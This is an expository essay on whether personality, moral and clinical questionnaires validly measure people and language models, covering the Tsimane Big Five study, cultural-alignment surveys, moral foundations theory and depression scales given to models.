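The best-known evidence for the second problem comes from the Tsimane, who forage and farm in lowland Bolivia. Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues, in *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, gave the Big Five Inventory to 632 adults from 28 villages. Participants averaged 1.2 years of schooling, so a Tsimane research assistant read the items aloud. The team translated the inventory from Spanish into Tsimane, had another translator translate it back, and dropped one of the 44 items because they couldn't find a Tsimane phrase that people understood consistently.

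The items didn't group into the five traits. Alpha was .69 for conscientiousness, .63 for extraversion, .58 for agreeableness, .54 for openness and only .31 for neuroticism. Even after the researchers rotated the Tsimane factors to match the pattern in 2,793 American students as closely as possible, congruence averaged .62, where 1 is a perfect match and .90 is the usual standard. The five-factor model also fitted badly (CFI .716), but this is weaker evidence, because Schimmack got .734 for the same inventory before adding factors for answering habits.

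Gurven and colleagues found two clearer factors, which they interpreted as prosociality and industriousness. Each combined items from several of the Big Five. "Reserved" and "talkative" both indicated prosociality, probably because the Tsimane understood "reserved" as modest rather than quiet. An American scoring key would count "talkative" toward extraversion and "reserved" against it.

The questionnaire measured real differences between people but did not separate them into the expected traits. People who scored high on extraversion seemed less shy to the interviewer (a correlation of −.58), but so did those who scored high on openness (−.51) and agreeableness (−.50).

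Defenders of the Big Five usually blame such failures on method, and Gurven and colleagues tested several versions of that reply:

- **Unfamiliarity with tests:** congruence was no better among people who had been to school (.58) or spoke Spanish (.56).
- **A habit of agreeing:** correcting for it left congruence at .60.
- **Confusing reverse-keyed items:** removing them raised congruence to .76, the largest improvement but still well short of .90.
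- **Biased self-descriptions:** when 430 adults described their spouses instead, congruence was .56.

These checks make a purely methodological explanation less likely, but they can't rule out mistranslation. Back-translation can confirm that the words match but miss a difference in meaning like the one in "reserved". The result also comes from a single society, while earlier studies had found the Big Five in more than 50 societies, though often among urban students.

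Van der Linden, Dunkel and colleagues (2018), including Gurven and von Rueden from the earlier study, later replied in *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?* They reanalysed the Tsimane data and found one general factor. It correlated with ratings of social engagement, and people's own scores overlapped with those from their spouses. They interpret the factor as social effectiveness, which they consider a human universal. This is a different claim from the original one, since a single general factor could be universal even if the five traits beneath it aren't.

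Researchers often treat the Big Five as the structure of human personality and ask whether a language model has it. The Tsimane result weakens the assumption that all people share this structure. If the structure varies among people, a model that reproduces it may resemble only the populations in which psychologists usually find it.

### Which populations models resemble

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared an early chatbot model (GPT-3.5, according to *Measuring the Machine*, 2026) with people from 65 nations. They collected 1,000 answers from the model to each question in the World Values Survey and compared 262 variables with the answers of 94,278 people. The model was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. Across 49 nations, its resemblance to a population fell with that population's cultural distance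 from the United States (r = −.70). Resemblance was even more strongly correlated with the United Nations' Human Development Index (r = .85), so the model's answers may have tracked wealth and education as much as Western culture.

GPT resembled WEIRD people in how it grouped words as well as in its opinions. Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", a person can pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category, or hair with shampoo because one is used on the other. WEIRD people tend to pair by category, and so did GPT, whose average was closest to those of the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. But on two of the 20 main dimensions of the survey answers, GPT was an outlier among all the nations, so even the nations closest to it weren't necessarily a good match.

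Newer models still lean the same way by default. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, placed models on a cultural map based on ten survey questions. One axis runs from concern with economic and physical security to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and political participation. The other runs from traditional to secular values. They tested 12 models, most of them small. All ten that they could place, including four Chinese models, fell in the self-expression half.

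The exact positions were much less reliable. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 map units, comparable to the distance between some countries. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the noise from rewording and resampling was larger than the spread between models. AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, had no position because it refused to answer the question on national pride.

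Resemblance also depends on whom the prompt asks about. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (September 2026), Daryani, Bogen and Daepp had four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) estimate how adults would answer the ten questions. On a differently scaled version of the map, the models' estimates when the prompt named no country were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the real positions of 40 countries. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre, so guessing the centre every time would have been more accurate. The models' estimates for adults in general were therefore not a good average of the world.

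Naming the country cut the error to between 0.15 and 0.24 units. The error was smallest for Iran (0.09) and largest for Thailand (0.40), and four of the five worst cases were in East and Southeast Asia. Each model's estimates for a country best matched a survey taken, on average, 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one, so someone who used the models as a source of national norms would get fairly good but somewhat outdated ones.

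### The same questionnaire in another language

If models learn different values from text in different languages, translating a questionnaire could change their scores. Shao and colleagues tested this in a September 2026 profiling study, using Chinese and English versions of seven questionnaires. In Chinese, models tended to score higher on extraversion, social dominance, and concern for authority, loyalty and purity. They tended to score lower on agreeableness, emotional stability, openness and fairness. The authority, loyalty, purity and fairness scores come from a moral questionnaire, and researchers dispute whether its structure holds across countries. GPT-5.4's overall profile changed least between languages, while the profiles of DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and the two Gemini models changed more.

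Language also affected whether models answered. The instructions allowed "N/A" for items that don't apply to an AI, and the researchers counted an item as unanswered only after five failed attempts. Models left 17.2% of items unanswered in English and 9.5% in Chinese. Every model left more unanswered in English, and for Kimi-K2 the figures were 34.1% and 6.5%.

These gaps can change a trait score even if no answer changes, because the score is the average of the answered items. Suppose a model tested in Chinese gives eight extraversion items a 4 and the other two a 2, for an average of 3.6. If it gives the same eight answers in English but skips the other two items, its average rises to 4.0. A reader could wrongly conclude that the model is more extraverted in English.

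Jeripity Venkata separated the effect of language from that of nationality by having users state their country both in English and in the country's main language. In the local language, Claude's advice was slightly more collectivist (by 0.14 points), Gemini's was slightly more individualist (by 0.14), and GPT-5.4's didn't change significantly. The p-values for Claude and Gemini were .017 and .034, so neither result is secure after correcting for three tests.

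Prompting a model in a country's language doesn't necessarily make its answers more like those of people there. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a model's moral and civic judgements varied with language but still matched WEIRD countries best. Greater proficiency in a language doesn't reliably improve the match either. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared models' answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with survey data. Google's Gemma models matched local opinion better in the languages they handled better, but the pattern was inconsistent for models from OpenAI and the research institute AI2.

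### Cultural profiles or unequal translations

One explanation for the language effects is that a model has several cultural profiles and the language determines which one it expresses. Another is that the translated questionnaires aren't equivalent, so the model is answering different questions in each language.

Daryani and colleagues' results partly support the first explanation. Naming a country moved the estimates toward that country's real survey position while the survey questions stayed the same, so translation can't account for the improvement. *The Culture Within* (2026) adds evidence from models' internal representations. Across 43 countries, those that a model represented similarly tended to have similar survey answers, with correlations of .28 to .54. Geographic distance alone gave a correlation of .25, only slightly below the weaker of these.

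But both studies concern what models have learned about countries. A model can have learned how Nigerians tend to answer without expressing the same values when someone writes to it in Hausa. If switching languages made models answer like people from the matching country, Vicario and colleagues should have found that answers in each language fitted its speakers about equally well.

Some research on people supports the second explanation. Gurven and colleagues cite research in which Spanish–English bilinguals understood the item "has an active imagination" differently in the two languages. The same people responded in both languages, so a difference between groups can't explain the result. Shao and colleagues also found that the language effects were concentrated in a subset of items. This fits a translation problem better than a general change of personality, which should affect most items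 for a trait. However, the affected items varied between models, which is harder to explain by translation alone.

Unequal translations and skipped items are therefore enough reason not to treat the Chinese and English scores as two personalities, though language may still have some real effect. A formal test of measurement invariance between the two versions would need far more than nine models. In a simpler experiment, several translators could put the Chinese questionnaire back into English, and researchers could give models both the original and the new English versions. If the new versions produced the Chinese scores, the wording probably caused the difference, and if they produced the original English scores, the language itself probably did.

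## The disputed factor structure of moral questionnaires

In 2004, Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced moral foundations theory, which proposes that all people share a structure of morality, as psychologists had proposed for personality with the Big Five. According to the theory, people judge right and wrong by quick intuitions of a few basic kinds, called foundations, but cultures and individuals differ in how much weight they give each one. The usual version has five foundations: care (protecting people from harm), fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority (respect for hierarchy and tradition) and purity (avoiding physical or spiritual contamination).

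Psychologists measure moral foundations with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which has 30 scored items, six for each foundation. In the first half, people rate how relevant considerations such as "whether or not someone suffered emotionally" (care) are to their moral judgements. In the second half, they rate their agreement with statements such as "It is more important to be a team player than to express oneself" (loyalty). A person's score for each foundation is the average of their six answers.

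Researchers often sort the five moral foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are "individualizing" because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and purity are "binding" because they hold groups together. Researchers disagree about whether people's answers support five separate scores, one score for each group, or some other number of scores.

### How many foundations the answers support

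The questionnaire's developers reported in 2011 that five factors fitted people's answers better than one or two. Later studies often found the same, but the five-factor model's fit was usually below the accepted standard. Harper and Rhodes (2021), in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, compared several structures in 322 British adults and included items on liberty, which some researchers consider a sixth foundation.

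| Structure | CFI |
|---|---|
| Five foundations | .73 |
| Five foundations under two broader factors | .72 |
| Five foundations and liberty | .66 |
| Traditionalism, compassion and liberty | .77 |
| The same three after dropping five items | .87 |

The last two rows show Harper and Rhodes's own proposal, which came from a factor analysis of an earlier sample. They chose which five items to drop after seeing how badly those items fitted the current sample, so the fit value of .87 is probably too high, and it is still below the usual cutoff of .95.

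The correlations between scores are more informative than the fit. In the same sample, loyalty and authority correlated .73. Their reliabilities were .74 and .79, so the highest correlation that measurement error allows is about .76 (the square root of .74 × .79). Care and fairness correlated .59, against a maximum of .63. Correlations between the two groups were much lower, from .05 to .27. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports the same two clusters in a Norwegian sample of 1,282 people. The questionnaire therefore seems to distinguish two groups of moral concerns fairly well, but it does not separate the foundations within each group well. Respondents' general tendency to answer high or low may also have raised the correlations.

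Comparing countries is harder still. In a 27-country study that Harper and Rhodes cite, students took a 20-item short form. In each of the first nine countries analysed, the five-factor model produced at least one impossible correlation above 1 between foundations, which suggests that the model had more factors than the data could separate. A revised model ran properly in six of the next nine countries but in only two of the last nine. Across the six, the CFI was .87 when only the structure had to match, .82 with equal loadings and .62 with equal intercepts, so the countries' average scores were not comparable.

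*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* defends the theory with data from 30 societies. The five factors held in both Western and non-Western samples, although the loadings differed. But this analysis pooled the societies into two groups, which can hide differences between countries in the same group. On the website The Righteous Mind, Haidt also defends the theory by criticizing short versions of the test, such as one study's version with two items per foundation. He gives 20 items in total as the acceptable minimum, which the 27-country study met.

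Some of the poor fit may come from the questionnaire's format. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analysed answers from 464,229 people and got a much better fit after allowing for the difference between relevance and agreement items. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, got a good fit with a model that had seven foundations, two broader factors and a general factor that may reflect a habit of agreeing. Their model split loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, and separated purity from sanctity. These results weaken the claim that the theory has failed, but they don't support using the original five scores.

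### Equality, proportionality and cooperation

Haidt and other developers of moral foundations theory have since revised it. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, replaced fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality, and someone can care about either, both or neither. Equality is about equal treatment and equal outcomes ("Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income"). Proportionality is about rewarding people for what they contribute ("I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money").

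The new questionnaire, the MFQ-2, has 36 items, six for each of the six foundations, and drops the relevance format. Atari and colleagues started with 116 candidate items and used data from 19 countries to choose the final set. Equality and proportionality correlated only .21 on average, from −.04 in Belgium to .47 in the United Arab Emirates, which is good evidence for treating them as separate foundations.

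The evidence for the whole structure is more mixed. The comparative fit index (CFI) was .979 when every item could load on every factor, but .896 in a stricter model of all the countries. Both figures come from the data used to choose the items. Purity scores also failed the test of whether they can be compared across countries. One loyalty item, about sports teammates, was more closely related to authority (.36) than to loyalty (.10).

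A rival theory, morality as cooperation, starts from game theory instead of a list of intuitions. Oliver Curry and colleagues argue that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation, and derive seven: helping family, loyalty to one's group, returning favours, bravery, deference, dividing resources fairly and respecting property. Purity isn't among them. Behavioral Scientist's *What's Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory* objects that moral foundations theory has no principle for predicting further foundations. The MFQ also counts loyalty to family and pride in one's country toward the same score, while Curry's theory traces them to different kinds of cooperation.

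Atari and colleagues answer that the founders of moral foundations theory never insisted on a fixed number of foundations, only on more than one. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats five as essential, but a theory that can add or split foundations after each dataset is hard to refute. Morality as cooperation makes a clearer prediction, though its questionnaire has problems too. *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey* reports that the original study found a good fit for the relevance half but not for the judgement half or the full questionnaire.

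### One set of answers, three profiles

The choice of factor structure changes what a reader learns from the same answers. For example, someone taking the MFQ-2, which uses a scale from 1 to 5, might give every care item a 4, every equality item a 5, every proportionality and loyalty item a 2, every authority item a 4 and every purity item a 3.

| Scoring | Resulting profile |
|---|---|
| Six factors | Equality 5, care 4, authority 4, purity 3, proportionality 2, loyalty 2 |
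| Five factors | Care 4, authority 4, fairness 3.5, purity 3, loyalty 2 |
| Two factors | Individualizing 3.7, binding 3.0 |

In the six-factor model, this person is a strong egalitarian who cares little about merit. In the five-factor model, they seem only moderately concerned about fairness, and less concerned about it than about authority. In the two-factor model, their high authority score is averaged into a low binding score. Someone who scored 2 on equality and 5 on proportionality would probably disagree with this person about taxes, but would have the same five-factor and two-factor profiles.

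The two-factor scores also depend on which factor includes proportionality. In the table, it is individualizing because it used to be part of fairness. If it were binding, the scores would be 4.5 and 2.75, and the gap between them would more than double.

### Moral and political profiles of language models

Researchers who give these questionnaires to language models usually use one of the human scoring schemes. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai et al., 2023) used the original five scores and, according to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), found that larger models matched human moral and political values more closely. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) also used five scores and found that personas could change the profile greatly. One persona raised authority and purity, while another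 lowered most of the foundations.

Other studies use or describe the MFQ-2, but not always correctly. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) gave it to four models in eight languages and calculated the six intended scores. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the six dimensions as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The MFQ-2 has no liberty scale and no single fairness scale, so readers can't tell what scores with those names would contain. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) also says that the 36-item MFQ-2 added liberty.

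Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality can affect the results for language models. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compared three models with versions that further training had made misaligned. The average proportionality score rose by 0.51, from −0.33 to 0.18, while equality fell by 0.12. A single fairness score would have averaged these opposite changes.

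Political interpretations of these profiles rest on research with people. *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) found that liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally. Pellert and colleagues later gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to older models such as BERT and found that the models stressed mostly norms associated with conservative views.

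Response bias can also produce the flat profile typical of conservatives. None of the MFQ's 30 items is reverse-keyed, so a model that answers 4 to everything gets this profile even if it has no political view. The choice of items also affects scores. Voelkel and Brandt, whom Harper and Rhodes cite, found that liberals strongly endorsed loyalty when the questions were about a labour union instead of a country. A model's low loyalty score may therefore reflect its answers about patriotism more than its view of loyalty.

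### Seventeen models and three tests

A moral profile would be more useful if it predicted a model's behavior. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues tested whether it does. They gave 17 models the MFQ, scored by its five original foundations, and two other questionnaires. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory measures both hostility toward women and "benevolent" sexism, such as the belief that men should protect women. The Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale measures beliefs such as the idea that Black Americans would do as well as white Americans if they tried harder. Each model answered every item separately, in five runs.

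Jung and colleagues first checked whether models' answers stayed the same after small changes to the prompt. When the items were paraphrased, most models were about as consistent as a sample of 144 people. Replacing the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark usually left at least 75% of answers unchanged. Reversing the order of the answer options changed far more. On the MFQ, models kept only 40–72% of their answers, and the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, changed every answer on the racism scale. The researchers call the overall reliability moderate. Some of the changes may be random, because the models ran at their default temperatures, but randomness can't easily explain why reversing the options changed so many more answers than altering the punctuation.

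They next checked convergent validity by testing three correlations found in human research. Models with higher sexism scores also had higher racism scores (a correlation of .47). Models that endorsed authority more strongly scored higher on benevolent sexism (.43), and those that endorsed fairness more strongly scored lower on hostile sexism (−.37). All three correlations were in the expected direction, but 17 models are too few to establish them. The 95% interval around .47 runs from about zero to .78, and the one around −.37 includes zero. Safety training could also produce these correlations by teaching some models to reject any statement that sounds prejudiced.

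For the comparison with behaviour, the researchers gave 16 of the models three realistic tasks:

- **Sexism:** write reference letters for 24 men and 24 women with matching ages and occupations. The score reflects how much more often stereotyped words appear for the expected gender.
- **Racism:** recommend neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who differ only in race. The score is the gap in an index of income, employment and similar measures between the areas recommended to white and Black users.
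- **Morality:** give advice on 227 dilemmas, each related to one foundation. GPT-4o judged whether the advice supported that foundation, and matched human judgements in 88% of a sample of 100.

The questionnaires failed this test, as their scores had negative or only weakly positive correlations with behaviour for all three subjects. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the sexism questionnaire but had the highest score for sexist language in its letters. Within model families, larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but show a larger racial gap in their recommendations.

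The tasks also have weaknesses. The published list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so letters about women will contain more of the listed words for grammatical reasons, which inflates the sexism scores. The housing task is less flawed, but it may partly measure knowledge of cities. A small model that can't tell rich neighbourhoods from poor ones can't steer anyone toward either, and Gemma 3 1B had almost no racial gap (0.01, compared with 3.21 for Qwen 2.5 72B). If larger models know more about cities and have also learned to reject racist statements, the questionnaire and the task will give conflicting results even if each measures something real.

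The moral dilemmas also differ from the questionnaire. One purity dilemma is about whether to confront a friend who rarely showers, while the MFQ's purity items include ones about chastity and what God would approve of, so a weak correlation between the two isn't surprising. Still, none of these three questionnaires would have given a company a good basis for predicting its model's behaviour in the matching task.

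### What researchers can conclude about a model's values

A questionnaire can still show which moral statements a model endorses under a particular prompt, if the result holds when the answer options are reversed. Inferring five separate values from those endorsements is risky, because even people's answers barely separate some of the five. The contrast between individualizing and binding concerns has better support in people, but researchers would have to show that models also differ along this contrast after response bias is removed.

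The foundations are also useful as labels for what a model writes. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) uses the six newer foundations to record which considerations appear in moral dilemmas and in models' reasoning about them, and doesn't treat the results as trait scores. This use requires only that a reader can recognize an appeal to loyalty in a text, whether or not loyalty is a dimension along which models differ.

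Realistic tasks allow more direct conclusions. If a model recommends poorer neighbourhoods to Black users in matched prompts, that is evidence of unequal treatment whatever the model says about race. In Jung and colleagues' advice task, each of the 16 models sided with authority in at most 34% of the authority dilemmas and supported fairness in at least 59% of the fairness dilemmas. But this doesn't establish that the models value fairness more, because the two sets of dilemmas were different. In one authority dilemma, for example, the boss wants an employee not to tell colleagues about an event, a request many people would also resist. Dilemmas that set fairness against authority, with human answers for comparison, would be a better test.

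## Clinical diagnoses treated as real entities

Researchers also give language models clinical questionnaires, which doctors use to screen people for depression, anxiety and other disorders. Unlike a high score for loyalty, a high score on one of these seems to show that something is wrong with the model. Psychiatrists already face this problem with people and call it reification, which means treating a label or classification as if it were an entity that causes what it describes.

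### Sad because of depression

Doctors diagnose depression from symptoms such as low mood and loss of interest, because they have no blood test or scan for it. If someone asks why a patient is sad, the answer "because she has depression" seems to explain the sadness but may only repeat it.

Kajanoja and Valtonen, in *A Descriptive Diagnosis or a Causal Explanation?*, contrast depression with a lung tumour. A tumour can cause a cough because the two are separate, so someone can have either without the other. But nobody can have depression, as psychiatrists define it, without low mood or loss of interest. On this view, depression can't explain low mood any more than "headache" explains a pain in the head.

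Kajanoja and Valtonen checked the websites of 30 health organizations. Sixteen described depression as the cause of its own symptoms, and none clearly presented it as a description of those symptoms. The American Psychiatric Association wrote on its site that "Depression causes feelings of sadness", although its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* calls its criteria descriptive. In Psychiatric Times (2024), Kajanoja and Valtonen clarified that they don't object to descriptive diagnoses, only to using them to explain the symptoms.

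The psychiatrist Awais Aftab disagrees with them in *The Explanatory Value of Descriptive Diagnosis*. Aftab argues that the criteria are a way to recognize depression but aren't all of it, since the condition also includes unlisted features and a poorly understood network of causes. People can sensibly say that a recession caused high unemployment, even though high unemployment is part of a recession, because unemployment can rise for other reasons. Likewise, loss of interest can occur in schizophrenia, dementia or depression, so attributing it to depression rules out the others.

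This is a good defence of what a psychiatrist does after a careful evaluation. The defence depends on the psychiatrist having considered the alternatives, and on research that links the diagnosis to family history, the course of the illness and response to treatment. A questionnaire score on its own has neither kind of support. Aftab also accepts that talking casually about diagnoses as causes leads people to imagine a single brain malfunction behind the symptoms.

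### Valid and useful diagnoses

The best-known criticism of the DSM on these grounds is *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (Hyman, 2010), by a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health. Hyman explains that the manual's third edition, in 1980, introduced checklists so that different doctors would reach the same diagnosis. In the 1970s, schizophrenia had appeared to be twice as common in the United States as in Britain because doctors diagnosed it differently. The diagnosis mattered for patients because lithium works for bipolar disorder but not for schizophrenia.

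The checklists improved agreement, but they were written before anyone understood the causes of the disorders. The third edition required six months of illness for a diagnosis of schizophrenia, while the World Health Organization's manual later required one month of symptoms. Hyman notes that no evidence supported the choice of six months. Two doctors who apply the same arbitrary rule will still agree, so the diagnosis can be reliable without being valid.

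Hyman's main complaint is that researchers then treated the categories as facts of nature. Grant reviewers and journals usually required DSM diagnoses, which created what Hyman calls an "epistemic prison". In schizophrenia, for example, problems with memory and thinking cause much of the lasting disability. The DSM criteria didn't include these problems, so the US drug regulator held that it could not recognize them as a target for new drugs on its own. Officials, academics and companies had to hold a series of meetings to change this.

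Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, propose a way to criticize such categories without discarding them. They call a diagnosis defined by its symptoms valid only if a "zone of rarity" separates it from other disorders and from health, meaning that few people have symptoms in between. A diagnosis defined by something more basic, such as a gene, is valid only if that feature differs clearly from those of similar conditions. Huntington's disease meets this standard because doctors can tell whether the abnormal gene is present. This all-or-nothing sense of "valid" is stricter and narrower than construct validity.

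A diagnosis is useful, by contrast, if it provides information about a patient's likely future, treatments that may work, or causes that researchers can test. Usefulness comes in degrees and depends on the purpose. The concept of schizophrenia may be invaluable to a psychiatrist but of little use to a criminal lawyer. Kendell and Jablensky conclude that most psychiatric diagnoses haven't been shown to be valid but that many are very useful. They don't conclude that those diagnoses are invalid, because few researchers had done the studies that could find a zone of rarity.

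### Counting the ways to be depressed

A DSM diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms over the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity* gives a formula for the number of ways to have at least K of N symptoms:

S(N, K) = Σ N! / (k!(N − k)!), summed from k = K to k = N

The count for depression takes three steps:

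1. There are 126 ways to have exactly five of the nine symptoms, 84 to have six, 36 to have seven, 9 to have eight and 1 to have all nine, which makes 256.
2. Some of these include neither low mood nor loss of interest. They use only the other seven symptoms, which gives 21 + 7 + 1 = 29 combinations.
3. Removing them leaves 256 − 29 = 227 combinations that meet the criteria.

Two patients with five symptoms each may have only one in common. If that symptom is disturbed sleep, and one patient sleeps too little while the other sleeps too much, they share no complaints. *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems* gives 16,400 symptom profiles when such variants are counted separately.

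Many of these combinations occur in practice. *Depression is not a consistent syndrome* reports 1,030 different profiles among 3,703 depressed outpatients, and 501 of the profiles belonged to one person each. But a few combinations are much more common than the rest. Spiller and colleagues found that the ten most common accounted for 55.4% of people with major depression, according to a summary of their study in National Elf Service's *The many faces of mental disorders*. The two results are compatible because Spiller and colleagues used a nine-item questionnaire, which allows at most 227 profiles, while a count of 1,030 requires dividing the symptoms more finely.

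Counting profiles also exaggerates the variety, because two people who differ on one symptom count as completely different. Buss, Watts and Lorenzo-Luaces (2023), in *Methods for quantifying the heterogeneity of psychopathology*, instead measured how much people's symptoms differed, for instance by the share of symptoms that only one of two people had. They tested whether patients within two official subtypes, melancholic and atypical depression, resemble one another more closely. In two large American datasets, they found no significant reduction in variety.

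Because the symptoms of depression vary, a total score is hard to interpret, and the choice of questionnaire makes it harder. The symptoms could still have a common cause, since one infection can affect people differently. *The 52 symptoms of major depression* (Fried, 2017) compared the content of seven common depression scales and found 52 different symptoms. Forty percent of them appeared in only one scale and 12% in all seven. Fried measured the overlap between two scales by dividing the number of symptoms they share by the number that appear in either. For example, two scales with 20 symptoms each that share 10 have an overlap of 10/30, or .33. The average across the seven scales was .36, so researchers risk a jingle fallacy if they assume that all seven measure the same thing because they are all called depression scales.

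### Dimensions, networks and treatment

This variety supports two alternatives to diagnostic categories. Dimensional approaches measure how much distress, fear or impulsiveness someone has, rather than classifying them as having a disorder or not. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff, although doctors still need one to decide whom to treat. Kendell and Jablensky point out that medicine does the same with blood pressure, which has no natural boundary between normal and high.

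According to network approaches, symptoms may cause one another. Someone who can't sleep becomes tired, tiredness makes it hard to concentrate, poor concentration leads to failures at work, and worry about those failures disturbs sleep. If the loop sustains itself, the symptoms occur together without a hidden disorder producing them all. A total score would then measure how many symptoms are active rather than a common cause.

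The main defence of the existing categories is that they guide treatment. According to *Problem-sustaining patterns*, more reliable diagnoses helped replace disputes between schools of therapy with decades of research on which treatments work for which disorders. The article concedes that the results are hard to apply to individuals, because the categories lack the validity they were supposed to have.

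The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) outlines a compromise in which the manual would keep diagnoses, with different levels of severity and detail, but add sections on a patient's circumstances, biological measures, and symptoms that occur across many disorders.

### What a symptom scale assumes

A depression scale is designed for someone who has a body, feelings and a recent past. *Depression-Burnout Overlap in Physicians* describes the Major Depression Inventory, on which people rate how often they have had ten problems in the last two weeks, from "at no time" to "all the time". The table groups the ten problems by what a language model would need in order to have them.

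| Problems | What the items assume | What researchers could observe in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed sleep, changed appetite, lack of energy | A body | Nothing equivalent |
| Sadness, lack of interest, bad conscience, weariness of life | Feelings | Whether its text expresses them |
| Lack of self-confidence, poor concentration | Abilities that the person can judge | Whether it abandons correct answers, or makes more errors in long tasks |
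| Changed activity | An earlier level for comparison | Changes during a conversation or between versions |

The two-week period is a problem for every item because a model in a new conversation has no previous two weeks to report on. An assistant that stores notes about earlier conversations has some record of that period, but the notes are about what users wrote and how the assistant replied.

The scoring doesn't distinguish items that don't apply from symptoms that are absent. A model doesn't sleep, so its most accurate available answer about disturbed sleep is "at no time", the same answer a person who sleeps well would give. A low total could therefore simply mean that the items don't apply. If the model instead reports two weeks of bad sleep, it is describing an imaginary person, and the total will include that person's symptoms.

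### Eleven inventories and 22 models

Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 22 models 11 questionnaires in Russian. Five of the questionnaires were clinical, including the Beck inventories for anxiety and depression. The others covered personality, attachment, hostility, and the "dark" traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Each model completed each questionnaire three times at every temperature setting tested.

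GigaChat, a Russian model, scored highest on the depression scales, while a small OpenAI model showed no symptoms. (The paper calls the OpenAI model both GPT-6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Luna, so the version is unclear.) Most models' answers indicated anxiety more than depression, and almost all models scored high on neuroticism. Qwen3 scored highest on aggression and Machiavellianism.

The prompt began by telling the model that it was a human taking a psychological questionnaire. Fedorinina and colleagues reasonably chose it because it produced the fewest refusals and the most usable answers. But Plisiecki and colleagues found that some models endorse far more distress when they answer as a person. The widespread neuroticism may therefore reflect the human role the models were given rather than the models themselves.

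The models' explanations, which the researchers collected after each test, fit this interpretation. Many described simulating an average, emotionally balanced person. In one, o4-mini wrote that it had answered "1" throughout because it had no real self on which to base preferences. Fedorinina and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may not reflect how a model produced its answers, but a row of identical answers is a response bias whatever its cause. Eighteen of the 22 models also had raised scores on a scale designed to detect people who present themselves too favourably. A psychologist who saw such a score in a patient would be more cautious about the patient's other answers.

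The clinical scores were the least stable. Fedorinina and colleagues compare this with people, whose symptoms change more than their personalities do. The resemblance is probably superficial, because people's symptoms change over weeks as their lives change, while nothing happens to a model between two runs. The measure of stability, the standard deviation divided by the mean, also makes low scores look unstable. A standard deviation of 1 point counts as 100% variation if the mean is 1 but only 5% if the mean is 20. This can't explain every case, since some scales with higher means also varied greatly.

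Different anxiety scales ranked the models fairly similarly, with correlations from .44 to .76. The depression scales agreed less (.34 to .63), and only one of their correlations was statistically significant. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 22 models. Still, two researchers using different depression scales could have ranked the models quite differently. Fried's results suggest that differences in the scales' content may be part of the reason.

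In a smaller experiment, 15 people filled in the questionnaires and had the chatbots they regularly used do the same. The researchers correlated each person's 40 scores with their chatbot's. All 15 correlations were positive, from .44 to .88, which the researchers interpret as partial alignment between models and their users.

Two strangers' scores could show a similar correlation, because some scales have higher typical scores than others for almost everyone. When the researchers analysed each questionnaire separately, none of the five clinical ones showed a significant association between people and their chatbots. Yet leaving out one of those five, the SCL-90 symptom checklist, lowered the overall correlation from .63 to .55. Differences in typical scores would produce this pattern. Comparing each chatbot with the other 14 people would show whether it resembled its own user more closely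 than it resembled them.

### Three readings of a high score

A high depression score for a model can support three different claims.

| Reading | The claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Description of text | Under this prompt, the model chooses answers that depressed people choose | The same result with new wordings, reversed options and separate conversations |
| Predictor of behaviour | The model will also write differently for users | A correlation with its replies in other conversations, without a persona |
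| Disorder | The model has a condition that harms it or its functioning | A lasting condition that researchers can identify without the questionnaire, and that causes distress or impairment |

The study of 22 models supports the first reading for the prompt and language it used, though less strongly where scores varied between runs. It can't support the second reading because Fedorinina and colleagues did not include behavioural tests. In other research on models, self-reports have often failed to predict behaviour, which is a reason to test the second reading before relying on it.

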